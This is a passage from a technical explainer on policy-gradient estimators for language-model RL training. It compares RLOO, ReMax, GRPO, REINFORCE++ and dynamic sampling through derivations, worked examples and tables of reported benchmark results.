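where $R_i$ is the shaped reward of response $y_i$ and $s_i$ is its score. Ahmadian and colleagues brought this estimator to RLHF and credit it to a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* The baseline is free in the sense that every response contributes a gradient term of its own as well as helping to form the baseline for the others.

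The proof that RLOO is unbiased takes one line. The average $\bar R_{-i}$ depends only on the other responses, which are independent of $y_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_{-i}\,s_i\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R_{-i}\big]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=0.$$

Each of the $G$ terms therefore has expectation $g$, the exact gradient, and so does their average. The terms are not independent, because each reward appears in the other terms' baselines, but this affects only the variance. The proof requires the responses to be sampled independently from the current policy. If the sampler discarded duplicate responses, for example, $y_j$ would depend on $y_i$ and the expectation would no longer factor.

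In the one-logit example the estimate has a simple form. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, each correct one has the advantage $\frac{G-k}{G-1}$ and each wrong one $-\frac{k}{G-1}$. Multiplying by the scores $1-p$ and $-p$ and averaging gives

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\frac{k\,(G-k)}{G\,(G-1)}.$$

This is the usual sample variance of the rewards, and its expectation is $p(1-p)$, the exact gradient. With $p=0.2$ and $G=4$:

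| Correct responses | Probability | RLOO estimate | Estimate with the full group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4096 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 0.1536 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.0256 | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.12 |

About 41% of groups have identical rewards and give an estimate of zero. This wastes computation but causes no bias, because the other groups give estimates above the exact gradient of 0.16, and the average over all groups is 0.16.

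### The full group mean only rescales the estimate

The last column of the table uses the average of all $G$ rewards, $\bar R$, as the baseline. Since $\bar R=\frac1G R_i+\frac{G-1}{G}\bar R_{-i}$,

$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(R_i-\bar R_{-i}\big).$$

The factor is the same for every response, so in every group the estimate is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the RLOO estimate. Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ shrinks a sample variance by the same factor, with $n=G$. The expected gradient loses $1/2$ of its length at $G=2$, $1/8$ at $G=8$ and $1/64$ at $G=64$.

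With plain gradient ascent, multiplying the learning rate by $G/(G-1)$ exactly cancels the factor of $(G-1)/G$. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each step by a running measure of gradient size, largely cancel it without any adjustment. The factor still matters when group sizes differ between prompts, because it reduces the weight of prompts with small groups more. It also matters when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, because it then shrinks the reward gradient but not the penalty's, which is equivalent to multiplying $\beta$ by $G/(G-1)$.

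*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, advises readers to expect only a slightly cleaner run from RLOO than from GRPO at reasonable group sizes. The algebra supports that advice as far as the baseline is concerned, but GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which weights prompts differently.

### An average over pairs

Comparing a response with the average of the others is the same as comparing it with each of them in turn and averaging:

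$$R_i-\bar R_{-i}=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}(R_i-R_j).$$

When we substitute this into the estimator, each pair of responses appears twice, once as $s_i(R_i-R_j)$ and once as $s_j(R_j-R_i)$. Those two terms add up to $(s_i-s_j)(R_i-R_j)$, and so

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\tfrac12\,(s_i-s_j)(R_i-R_j).$$

Each pair pushes the parameters to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one, in proportion to the gap in reward. DPO's gradient contains the same difference of two scores. A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the estimate unchanged.

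This is also the standard unbiased formula for the sample covariance between rewards and scores. Because the score has mean zero, the population covariance equals the exact gradient $\mathbb{E}[R\,s]$, so RLOO estimates the gradient without bias.

### What an estimated baseline costs

An average of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample is a U-statistic, and Hoeffding developed the theory of such averages in 1948. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies that theory to policy gradients. Despite the title, the estimator in its main analysis is RLOO, because it uses the leave-one-out mean and does not divide by the standard deviation.

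Their benchmark is an oracle estimator that subtracts the true expected reward $\mu=\mathbb{E}[R]$, which no practical method has. Adding and subtracting $\mu$ splits RLOO into the oracle and a remainder:

$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}=\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i (R_i-\mu)\,s_i}_{\text{oracle}}\;-\;\underbrace{\frac1G\sum_i(\bar R_{-i}-\mu)\,s_i}_{\text{error in the baseline}}.$$

The oracle part averages $G$ independent terms, so its variance is of order $1/G$. In the remainder, the error of each baseline already has a variance of order $1/G$, and averaging over the group divides by about $G$ again, which makes the order $1/G^2$. The two parts are uncorrelated. Written over pairs, the remainder consists of products such as $(R_j-\mu)\,s_i$, which average to zero when either response is held fixed. For bounded rewards, Zhou and colleagues obtain

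$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_{\text{RLOO}}-g\|^2=\frac{v}{G}+O\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}{G^2}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the oracle estimate from a single response.

The remainder can also be computed exactly. Taking the expected square of the products above gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2+\|g\|^2}{G(G-1)}.$$

If score norms are roughly equal and the gradient is small compared with the noise, $v$ is about $\mathrm{Var}(R)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$ and the total variance is about $v/(G-1)$. The oracle achieves the same variance with $G-1$ responses, so not knowing the expected reward is like losing about one response per group. Compared with the oracle at the same group size, the variance is 100% higher at $G=2$, 33% higher at $G=4$, 14% higher at $G=8$ and under 2% higher at $G=64$, the group size DeepSeek used when it introduced GRPO.

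In the one-logit example the exact variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(1-2p)^2}{G}+\frac{2p^2(1-p)^2}{G(G-1)}.$$

At $p=0.2$ and $G=8$, RLOO's variance is 0.0081, compared with 0.0072 for the oracle. At $p=0.5$, the expected reward is the optimal baseline, so the oracle has no variance and RLOO's variance consists entirely of the remainder.

Zhou and colleagues measured these errors on 500 synthetic arithmetic problems with a verifier's 0/1 reward. They computed gradients for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, its instruction-tuned version, and the tuned version with worked examples in its prompt. For each model, they compared using no baseline, the leave-one-out mean, and the true expected reward, with group sizes from 4 to 64. Using no baseline gave the largest error in every case. The leave-one-out mean gave an error already close to that of the true expected reward at $G=8$ and nearly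 the same at $G=32$ and $G=64$, roughly in line with the $1/(G-1)$ rule.

### When the oracle is optimal

The oracle is a good target only if the expected reward is a good baseline. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as $G$ grows, RLOO's error is no larger than that of any estimator whose baseline depends only on the prompt, and strictly smaller than that of the estimator with no baseline. Both results assume that, for each prompt, the squared score norm is uncorrelated with the reward, since only then is the expected reward the constant baseline that minimizes variance.

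They defend the assumption by pointing to the success of PPO and other methods that use the expected reward as a baseline. This is weak support, because a method can work well with a baseline that is only decent. Huang and colleagues reduced the noise by about 20% by weighting the leave-one-out mean by score norms, which suggests that the correlation is not zero in practice. In the one-logit example at $p=0.8$, where the correlation is extreme, RLOO has a higher variance than even using no baseline (0.0081 versus 0.0008 for $G=8$). The arithmetic experiment showed no such reversal, even for the strongest of its three models.

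### How large a group to sample

A larger group improves the estimate for each prompt, but for a fixed number of responses it leaves fewer prompts in the batch. With $B$ prompts and $G$ responses each, the mean squared error has the form

$$\frac{c_1}{B}+\frac{c_2}{BG}+\frac{c_3}{BG^2}.$$

Here $c_1$ measures how much the exact gradient varies from prompt to prompt, $c_2$ is the average oracle variance for one response, and $c_3$ sets the size of the remainder. No number of responses per prompt reduces the $c_1$ term. Fixing the budget $N=BG$ and substituting $B=N/G$ turns the expression into

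$$\frac1N\Big(c_1G+c_2+\frac{c_3}{G}\Big),\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\quad G^*=\sqrt{c_3/c_1}.$$

The budget cancels out of $G^*$. Zhou and colleagues call this a universal scaling law, in the sense that the best group size depends on the data and the model but not on the budget, the number of training steps or the learning-rate schedule. (With the exact remainder, which has $G(G-1)$ in place of $G^2$, the best size is $1+\sqrt{c_3/c_1}$.)

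Suppose $\theta$ raises the log-odds of success on two equally common kinds of prompt, with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5. Their exact gradients are 0.09 and 0.25, so $c_1=0.08^2=0.0064$. The remainder's constant $2p^2(1-p)^2$ averages 0.0706. The best group size is then $1+\sqrt{11}$, or about 4. If the pass rates were closer together, new prompts would add less information and larger groups would be worthwhile.

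Zhou and colleagues use the gradient's mean squared error to bound the gap between the trained policy's expected reward and the best achievable one. With a constant learning rate, the bound falls geometrically to a floor proportional to that error. With a learning rate that shrinks like $1/n$ after $n$ steps, the bound also shrinks like $1/n$, with a constant set by the error. Both results require the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the remaining gap. The one-logit example violates this condition because its gap is $1-p$ and its squared gradient is $p^2(1-p)^2$, so their ratio goes to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that $G^*$ minimizes an upper bound, so the actual gap may be smallest at a different group size. Under stronger assumptions, they derive the limiting distribution of the gap itself, in which RLOO differs from the oracle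 only by terms of order $1/G^2$.

They tested the law by using GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each step used 1,024 responses, and they repeated the training five times for each group size from 4 to 128. A group size of 32 had the highest mean accuracy at every checkpoint from step 300 to step 800, although 16 came very close at two of them. Most of the differences were not statistically significant.

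On the harder MATH problems they varied the budget and trained a 7-billion-parameter model once per setting. Test accuracy, in percent, was:

| Responses per step | $G=4$ | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.77 | 74.91 | 77.53 | 76.27 | **78.17** | 77.43 |
| 2,048 | 77.03 | 76.79 | 76.97 | 77.93 | **78.19** | 76.65 |
| 4,096 | 76.91 | 77.13 | 77.01 | 76.73 | 77.03 | **77.57** |

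The best group size is 64 for two budgets and 128 for the largest. Zhou and colleagues attribute this shift to the limited supply of distinct prompts. The theory predicts a single peak in each row, but accuracy goes up and down several times, so random variation between runs could easily explain which sizes scored best. It is safer to conclude that group size matters little over a wide range, since the best and worst settings differ by less than one point at the largest budget.

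*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) objects to all group baselines because they need several generations per prompt and because an average over a small group is noisy. The noise is a serious problem at $G=2$ but a minor one at $G=8$. The need for several generations is a stronger objection when prompts are plentiful and differ a lot, because $c_1$ is large and each repeated prompt takes the place of a new one.

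### ReMax and the greedy baseline

ReMax samples one response $y$ and generates a second, $y^{\text{greedy}}$, by always choosing the most probable next token. Its estimate is

$$\hat g_{\text{ReMax}}=\big(R(y)-R(y^{\text{greedy}})\big)\,s(y).$$

The greedy response depends on the prompt and the parameters but not on the sampled $y$. Its reward is therefore constant with respect to the sampling, so subtracting it adds no bias. The reward changes with the parameters, but this adds no bias either, because the algorithm never differentiates through it.

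Unlike RLOO, ReMax doesn't train on the response that supplies its baseline. It therefore generates two responses and computes a gradient for one. PPO generates one response and computes gradients for two networks, the policy and the critic. By this count, which Li and colleagues give in their paper on ReMax, ReMax is faster whenever generating a response takes less time than a gradient computation. They timed both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with four GPUs and texts of 512 tokens:

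| Method | Optimizer state moved off the GPU | Batch size | Generation | Gradient step | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| ReMax | Yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| ReMax | No | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |

PPO did not fit in memory without moving the optimizer state off the GPU, so much of ReMax's advantage came from using less memory. DPO took 1.4 hours. The comparison is less favourable to ReMax for long reasoning responses, where generation tends to take most of the training time.

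Whether the greedy baseline reduces variance depends on how typical the greedy response is. In the one-logit example, it never does so. Below $p=0.5$, the greedy response is wrong, so the baseline is 0 and ReMax is plain REINFORCE with an extra generation. Above $p=0.5$, the baseline is 1, so correct responses give an estimate of 0 and wrong ones give $p$. The mean is still $p(1-p)$, but the variance is $p^3(1-p)$. At $p=0.8$, the variance is 0.1024, which is 16 times the variance without a baseline.

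A more realistic case is a policy with 1,000 almost equally likely responses, of which 800 are correct. The variance from one response is about 0.80 with no baseline. With ReMax, it is about 0.20 if the greedy response is correct and 0.80 if it is wrong. RLOO with $G=2$ generates two responses, as ReMax does, and has a variance of 0.16 whether or not the greedy response is correct, but it has to compute gradients for both responses. In general, when score norms are equal, the greedy baseline adds $\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2\,(R(y^{\text{greedy}})-\mu)^2$ to the oracle's variance.

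Li and colleagues analyse the case of two possible responses with positive rewards $r_1>r_2$, where the better one has probability $p$. The greedy baseline reduces variance if

$$p<\frac12+\frac{r_2}{2(r_1-r_2)}.$$

If $r_2$ is at least half of $r_1$, the right-hand side is at least 1 and the baseline always helps. ReMax was designed for this situation. A reward model's scores often include a large component shared by all responses to a prompt, and subtracting the greedy reward removes most of it. With a verifier, a wrong response earns 0, so there is no shared component to remove.

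The ReMax paper suggests that the extra variance late in training could even help, because slower convergence might keep the policy from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model. Its own results give little support for this. Training a Mistral 7B model with ReMax on 20,000 prompts from one dataset raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions, from 92.78% to 94.78%, but with 40,000 prompts the win rate was only 92.80%. The paper calls this over-optimization and concludes that the training needs regularization.

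### Comparisons with PPO and GRPO

The original experiments set out to show that RLHF could do without PPO's critic. Ahmadian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on summarization (TL;DR) and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), with GPT-4 judging the results against reference responses. Win rates, in percent, were:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
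|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $G=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, $G=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO outscored PPO by up to 32 points, but the largest gap probably reflects a failed PPO run. On HH with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. RLOO also trained on more responses per prompt than PPO. REINFORCE with a moving average of past rewards is a fairer comparison for PPO, since it uses one response per prompt and no critic. It scored 3 points higher than PPO on summarization.

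RLOO was also more robust than RAFT, which fine-tunes on the best of several samples, when Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards. This is because independent noise with mean zero leaves RLOO's expected gradient unchanged and only adds variance, whereas it can change which response RAFT picks as the best.

In Li and colleagues' comparison on the HH data with Llama 2, ReMax reached about the same reward as PPO. Its responses beat the starting model's in 81.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 78.3% for PPO and 68.3% for DPO. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over PPO is at most weak evidence that ReMax is better. Running ReMax on a model already trained with DPO gave the highest rate, 84.7%. In a separate run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, REINFORCE without a baseline had far larger gradients than ReMax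 and reached a lower reward.

More recent comparisons show smaller differences. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports nearly equal rewards for PPO (0.5665) and GRPO (0.5747), which has no critic, after 250 steps on a number puzzle.

RLOO and GRPO performed similarly in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), which trained a model to locate items on a screen. RLOO averaged 65.7% over three benchmarks and GRPO 65.3%, and the paper does not claim that RLOO is better in general.

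*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that an agent trained to search and read the web performed clearly better, wrote longer outputs and read more pages when RLOO replaced GRPO and all other settings stayed the same. But the swap also replaced reused samples with fresh ones and removed GRPO's normalization, so RLOO's baseline may have contributed little to the gain.

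Apple also uses RLOO in production, as the main RLHF algorithm for both its on-device and server models, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Apple's system generates responses while it updates the policy, and the generators load new weights only periodically. Some responses can therefore come from a slightly older policy, in which case RLOO is only approximately unbiased.

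## What GRPO's normalization does to the objective

RLOO's average gradient is the exact gradient of the expected reward. GRPO grades the same kind of group but rescales the rewards once more, so that the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\hat\sigma},\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\bar r)^2}.$$

If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero. Subtracting the full group mean only scales the gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by $\hat\sigma$ has a larger effect because $\hat\sigma$ varies from prompt to prompt. To isolate that effect, we assume fresh samples from the current policy and no KL penalty.

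With 0/1 rewards and $k$ correct responses, a correct response has the advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For example, if one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven failures has −0.38. In the one-logit example, GRPO's gradient estimate is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, whereas RLOO's was their sample variance. At $p=0.2$ and $G=4$, GRPO's estimate averages 0.265, which is 1.66 times the exact gradient of 0.16. The learning rate could absorb this factor if it were constant, but it depends on the pass rate.

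### From weights to an objective

For 0/1 rewards, Davis and Recht show that a whole family of weighting schemes amounts to gradient ascent on some function $h(p)$ of the pass rate, averaged over prompts. Suppose the weight on a response's score depends only on whether the response is correct and on how many of the other $G-1$ responses are. With $s$ of the others correct, write $b_s$ for the weight of a correct response and $a_s$ for that of a wrong one. The correct responses contribute $b_s\nabla p$ to the average gradient and the wrong ones contribute $a_s\nabla(1-p)$, which add up to $(b_s-a_s)\nabla p$. Since $s$ follows a binomial distribution, the expected gradient is

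$$h'(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad h'(p)=\sum_{s=0}^{G-1}(b_s-a_s)\binom{G-1}{s}p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

This is the gradient of $h(p)$ by the chain rule. The weights therefore change the length of the expected gradient on a single prompt but not its direction, and in a batch they change how much each prompt counts. For RLOO, $b_s-a_s=1$ for every $s$, so $h(p)=p$.

Rejection sampling gives a different objective. It samples $G$ responses and averages the scores of the correct ones, skipping the prompt if there are none. The formula then reduces to $h'(p)=\big(1-(1-p)^G\big)/p$, which approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$, as $G$ grows. Sampling until a fixed number of responses are correct makes the objective exactly $\log p$.

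For GRPO, the large-group limit is the easiest case. The group mean approaches $p$ and the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected gradient becomes

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big[\,2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big].$$

The table gives the weight $h'(p)$ that each objective puts on $\nabla p$.

| Pass rate | Expected reward, $p$ | GRPO limit, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | Rejection sampling limit, $\log p$ |
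|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.01 |

The arcsine objective gives equal extra weight to prompts the model almost always fails and prompts it almost always solves, whereas the logarithm gives extra weight only to the hard ones. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes the same pattern for individual responses. When the pass rate is below one half, GRPO reinforces a success more than it penalizes a failure, and above one half it does the reverse.

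*Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) converts a pass rate $p$ to $\psi=\arcsin\sqrt p$, a scale on which the large-group GRPO update treats all prompts equally. On this scale, improving from 1% to 10% is a gain of 0.22, more than twice the 0.10 gained by improving from 50% to 60%.

### Small groups barely change the objective

In practice, groups often have 4 to 16 responses, and the arcsine limit can be a poor approximation at these sizes. In the extreme case of $G=2$, a pair with one success and one failure always has a standard deviation of 1/2, so dividing by it only doubles every nonzero estimate. In the formula above, $b_0=1$, $a_0=0$, $b_1=0$ and $a_1=-1$, so $h'(p)=(1-p)+p=1$ and the objective is exactly $p$.

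With $G=4$, a group containing both outcomes has a standard deviation of either 0.433 or 0.5, so the division is still close to constant. The formula gives

$$h'(p)=\sqrt3-(2\sqrt3-3)\,p(1-p),$$

which ranges only from 1.62 at $p=0.5$ to 1.73 at the extremes. For larger groups the sum has to be computed numerically. The next table shows the weight relative to its value at $p=0.5$. The weight at $1-p$ is the same as at $p$.

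| Pass rate | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=64$ | Arcsine limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 3.40 | 5.03 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 3.93 | 15.8 |

With eight responses, a prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts counts 1.4 times as much as one it solves half the time, not five times as much, because most of its groups contain no success and contribute nothing. A group that does contain a success usually has only one, whose advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$. This value is also an upper bound on $h'(p)$. Some implementations add a constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht note that a large constant also moves the objective back toward $p$.

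### Graded rewards

With a reward model, scores can take any value, which changes the result for $G=2$. The standard deviation of two rewards is half the distance between them, so the higher-scoring response gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however far apart the rewards are. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore produce the same update as rewards of 0.51 and 0.50. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, conclude that groups of two keep only the information about which response scored higher.

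With $G=2$, GRPO's average update raises a response's chance of scoring higher than another sample from the same policy, which can conflict with raising the expected reward. Suppose cautious responses to a prompt always score 0.3, while bold ones score 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Bold responses have the higher mean, 0.4, but score lower than cautious ones 60% of the time. On average, RLOO would make bold responses more probable, while GRPO would make them less probable. With graded rewards, the normalization can therefore reverse the direction of the expected gradient even on a single prompt, which is impossible with 0/1 rewards.

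This problem disappears as the group grows, because $\hat\sigma$ approaches a constant for each prompt. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then follows the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt. A prompt whose responses all score about the same therefore gets a large weight. If the small differences between those scores are mostly reward model errors, the normalization amplifies them.

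### Dividing by response length

GRPO's original loss also averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the group. The score $s(y_i)$ is a sum over tokens, so this replaces $A_i\,s(y_i)$ with $A_i\,s(y_i)/l_i$, where $l_i$ is the number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that long wrong responses are then penalized less per token than short wrong ones, and long correct responses are reinforced less per token than short correct ones.

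If we treat the baseline as a fixed number $b$ and leave out the standard deviation, the average of $\frac{r-b}{l}\,s(y)$ is the exact gradient of the expected value of $(r-b)/l$. In effect, the policy is maximizing a reward that depends on length. For $b=0.5$, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.0005 and one of 4,000 tokens gets −0.000125, so this objective favors longer wrong responses. It also favors shorter correct ones. The baseline adds no bias when every response has the same multiplier, but here the multiplier $1/l$ depends on the response.

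Researchers have often taken the steady growth in response length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's GRPO training as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of it. The formula predicts longer wrong responses and shorter correct ones more clearly than it predicts overall growth. If wrong and correct responses have the same length and $b$ equals the pass rate, the incentives to lengthen wrong responses and shorten correct ones are equally strong, so lengthening every response equally would not improve the objective.

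Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the standard deviation and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of by $l_i$. On fresh samples this is RLOO up to a constant factor. They compared it with GRPO by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH questions with 0/1 rewards. Responses lengthened as the reward rose under both methods, but under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO restrained the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong responses while maintaining accuracy. This agrees with the predicted bias, but the experiment removed both normalizations at once, so it does not measure the effect of either alone.

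The length bias also occurs in implementations of PPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source ones and found that all divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into sequences of fixed length, so the divisor is constant.

### Normalizing over the whole batch

Another way to keep rewards on a convenient scale is to divide them by one standard deviation computed over the entire batch. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions. The simpler one needs only one response per prompt and standardizes the rewards, including the KL penalty, with the batch mean and standard deviation. The other samples a group of responses per prompt, subtracts the group mean, and then divides by the batch standard deviation.

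REINFORCE++ divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In a batch of 1,024 responses, one response hardly affects that number, so dividing by it scales every prompt's gradient by nearly the same factor. The prompts keep almost the same relative weights as under RLOO, so the objective is almost the same too. The length bias remains, because the REINFORCE++ loss as written still divides by the length of each response.

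Hu and colleagues prove that GRPO's advantage is biased for normally distributed rewards, meaning that the average normalized advantage for a given true advantage does not equal that true advantage. Changing the units of reward would also make the two unequal, so the important part of the proof is that the scaling factor depends on the response's reward. In a group of $G$ responses, none can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the group mean, so with eight responses the advantage never exceeds 2.65. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the danger when they warn that a standard deviation near zero makes the advantage explode, but it can turn negligible differences in reward into advantages of ordinary size.

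Their experiments compare GRPO with one or other version of REINFORCE++:

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| General chat (Chat-Arena-Hard) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Logic puzzles, average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
| MATH-500, after training on MATH | 73.00 | 72.00 |
| AMC 2023, after training on MATH | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| AIME 2024, after training on MATH | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average | 22.58 | 24.10 |

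The difference is large only on the logic puzzles. The chat result is notable because REINFORCE++ used one response per prompt, while GRPO used four. In the tool-use test, REINFORCE++ also used a different estimator of the KL penalty, so its 1.5-point lead may not come from the normalization.

Hu and colleagues also trained models on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. GRPO scored 95.0% on those problems and 0.0% on AIME 2025, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem, GRPO scored 0.4% and REINFORCE++ scored 40.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting caused by group normalization. But REINFORCE++ had also fitted the training problems less closely, and stopping GRPO earlier might have narrowed the gap.

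### Groups with mixed rewards

Only groups with both correct and wrong responses produce a gradient. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the advantages within these mixed groups, mostly for the version without division by the standard deviation. The 2026 revision states that the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate over all groups. The bias in the title appears only after excluding groups with identical rewards.

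With $p=0.2$ and $G=4$, about 59% of groups are mixed. The average share of correct responses in those groups is 0.337, because the many groups with no correct responses are excluded. The baseline is therefore too high on hard prompts and, by symmetry, too low on easy ones. Yang and colleagues infer that GRPO undervalues correct responses to hard prompts. In this example, a correct response in a mixed group has an average advantage of 0.605, although its reward exceeds the true pass rate by 0.8.

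Nearly all of that shortfall comes instead from a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which applies to every response on every prompt and so doesn't disadvantage hard prompts. Over *all* groups, a correct response has an average advantage of 0.6, which is this factor times 0.8. Correcting for the factor raises the figure in mixed groups to 0.806, slightly above the true value.

The gradient depends on correct and wrong responses together. Groups with identical rewards contribute zero, so restricting the average to mixed groups divides a prompt's mean gradient by the probability of a mixed group,

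$$m(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

This makes the gradient from a hard prompt larger. Whether it changes the objective depends on what the training loop does with the other groups. For example, two equally common kinds of prompt might have pass rates of 0.1 and 0.5, with RLOO advantages computed at $G=4$. Their exact gradients in the one-logit example are 0.09 and 0.25, and their chances of producing a mixed group are 0.344 and 0.875.

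| Treatment of groups with identical rewards | Contribution at $p=0.1$ | Contribution at $p=0.5$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the batch | 0.045 | 0.125 | 0.36 |
| Replace them with new prompts | 0.074 | 0.205 | 0.36 |
| Resample the same prompt until mixed | 0.131 | 0.143 | 0.92 |

Dynamic sampling replaces prompts whose sampled responses all receive the same reward with new prompts. Let $m(p)$ be the probability that a prompt's responses receive different rewards. A hard prompt then has a gradient larger by the factor $1/m(p)$ when it enters the batch, but it enters less often, by the factor $m(p)$. These factors cancel, so the whole gradient grows by one common factor. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that dynamic sampling also only rescales the objective when GRPO's normalized advantages are used.

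Resampling the same prompt until it yields a mixed group removes the second factor, so the objective does change. With $G=2$ and normalized advantages, the weight on $\nabla p$ becomes $1/(2p(1-p))$, and the objective is half the log-odds of success. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the general weight for GRPO and shows that it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. The paper presents this as a property of GRPO itself, but its calculation assumes a mixed group for every prompt, so the result describes this kind of resampling. If groups that aren't mixed stay in the batch and contribute zero, the weight never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$.

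Dynamic sampling can still help by making each batch more informative. In experiments by Okonkwo and colleagues with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and $G=8$, it raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.6 to 1.7 points over GRPO after the same number of updates, but it generated 2.4 to 2.9 times as many responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, only 47% of GRPO's groups were mixed, so filling the batch with mixed groups roughly doubled the number that contributed to each update. Training time rose from 19.8 to 41.6 hours.

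Yang and colleagues propose a different remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate of the model's overall accuracy and compares each group's success rate with it. If the group did worse, HA-DW enlarges the advantages of correct responses and shrinks those of wrong ones, and it does the opposite if the group did better. The adjustment grows exponentially with the difference between the two rates.

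Adding HA-DW to GRPO changed average accuracy as follows:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 → 48.7 | 64.2 → 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 → 52.5 | 72.2 → 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 → 27.1 | 46.0 → 48.4 |

It also improved the averages of two GRPO variants, GSPO and DAPO, on all three models. On MATH-500 with the 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 3.4 points on the hardest problems, and results on the other problems were similar.

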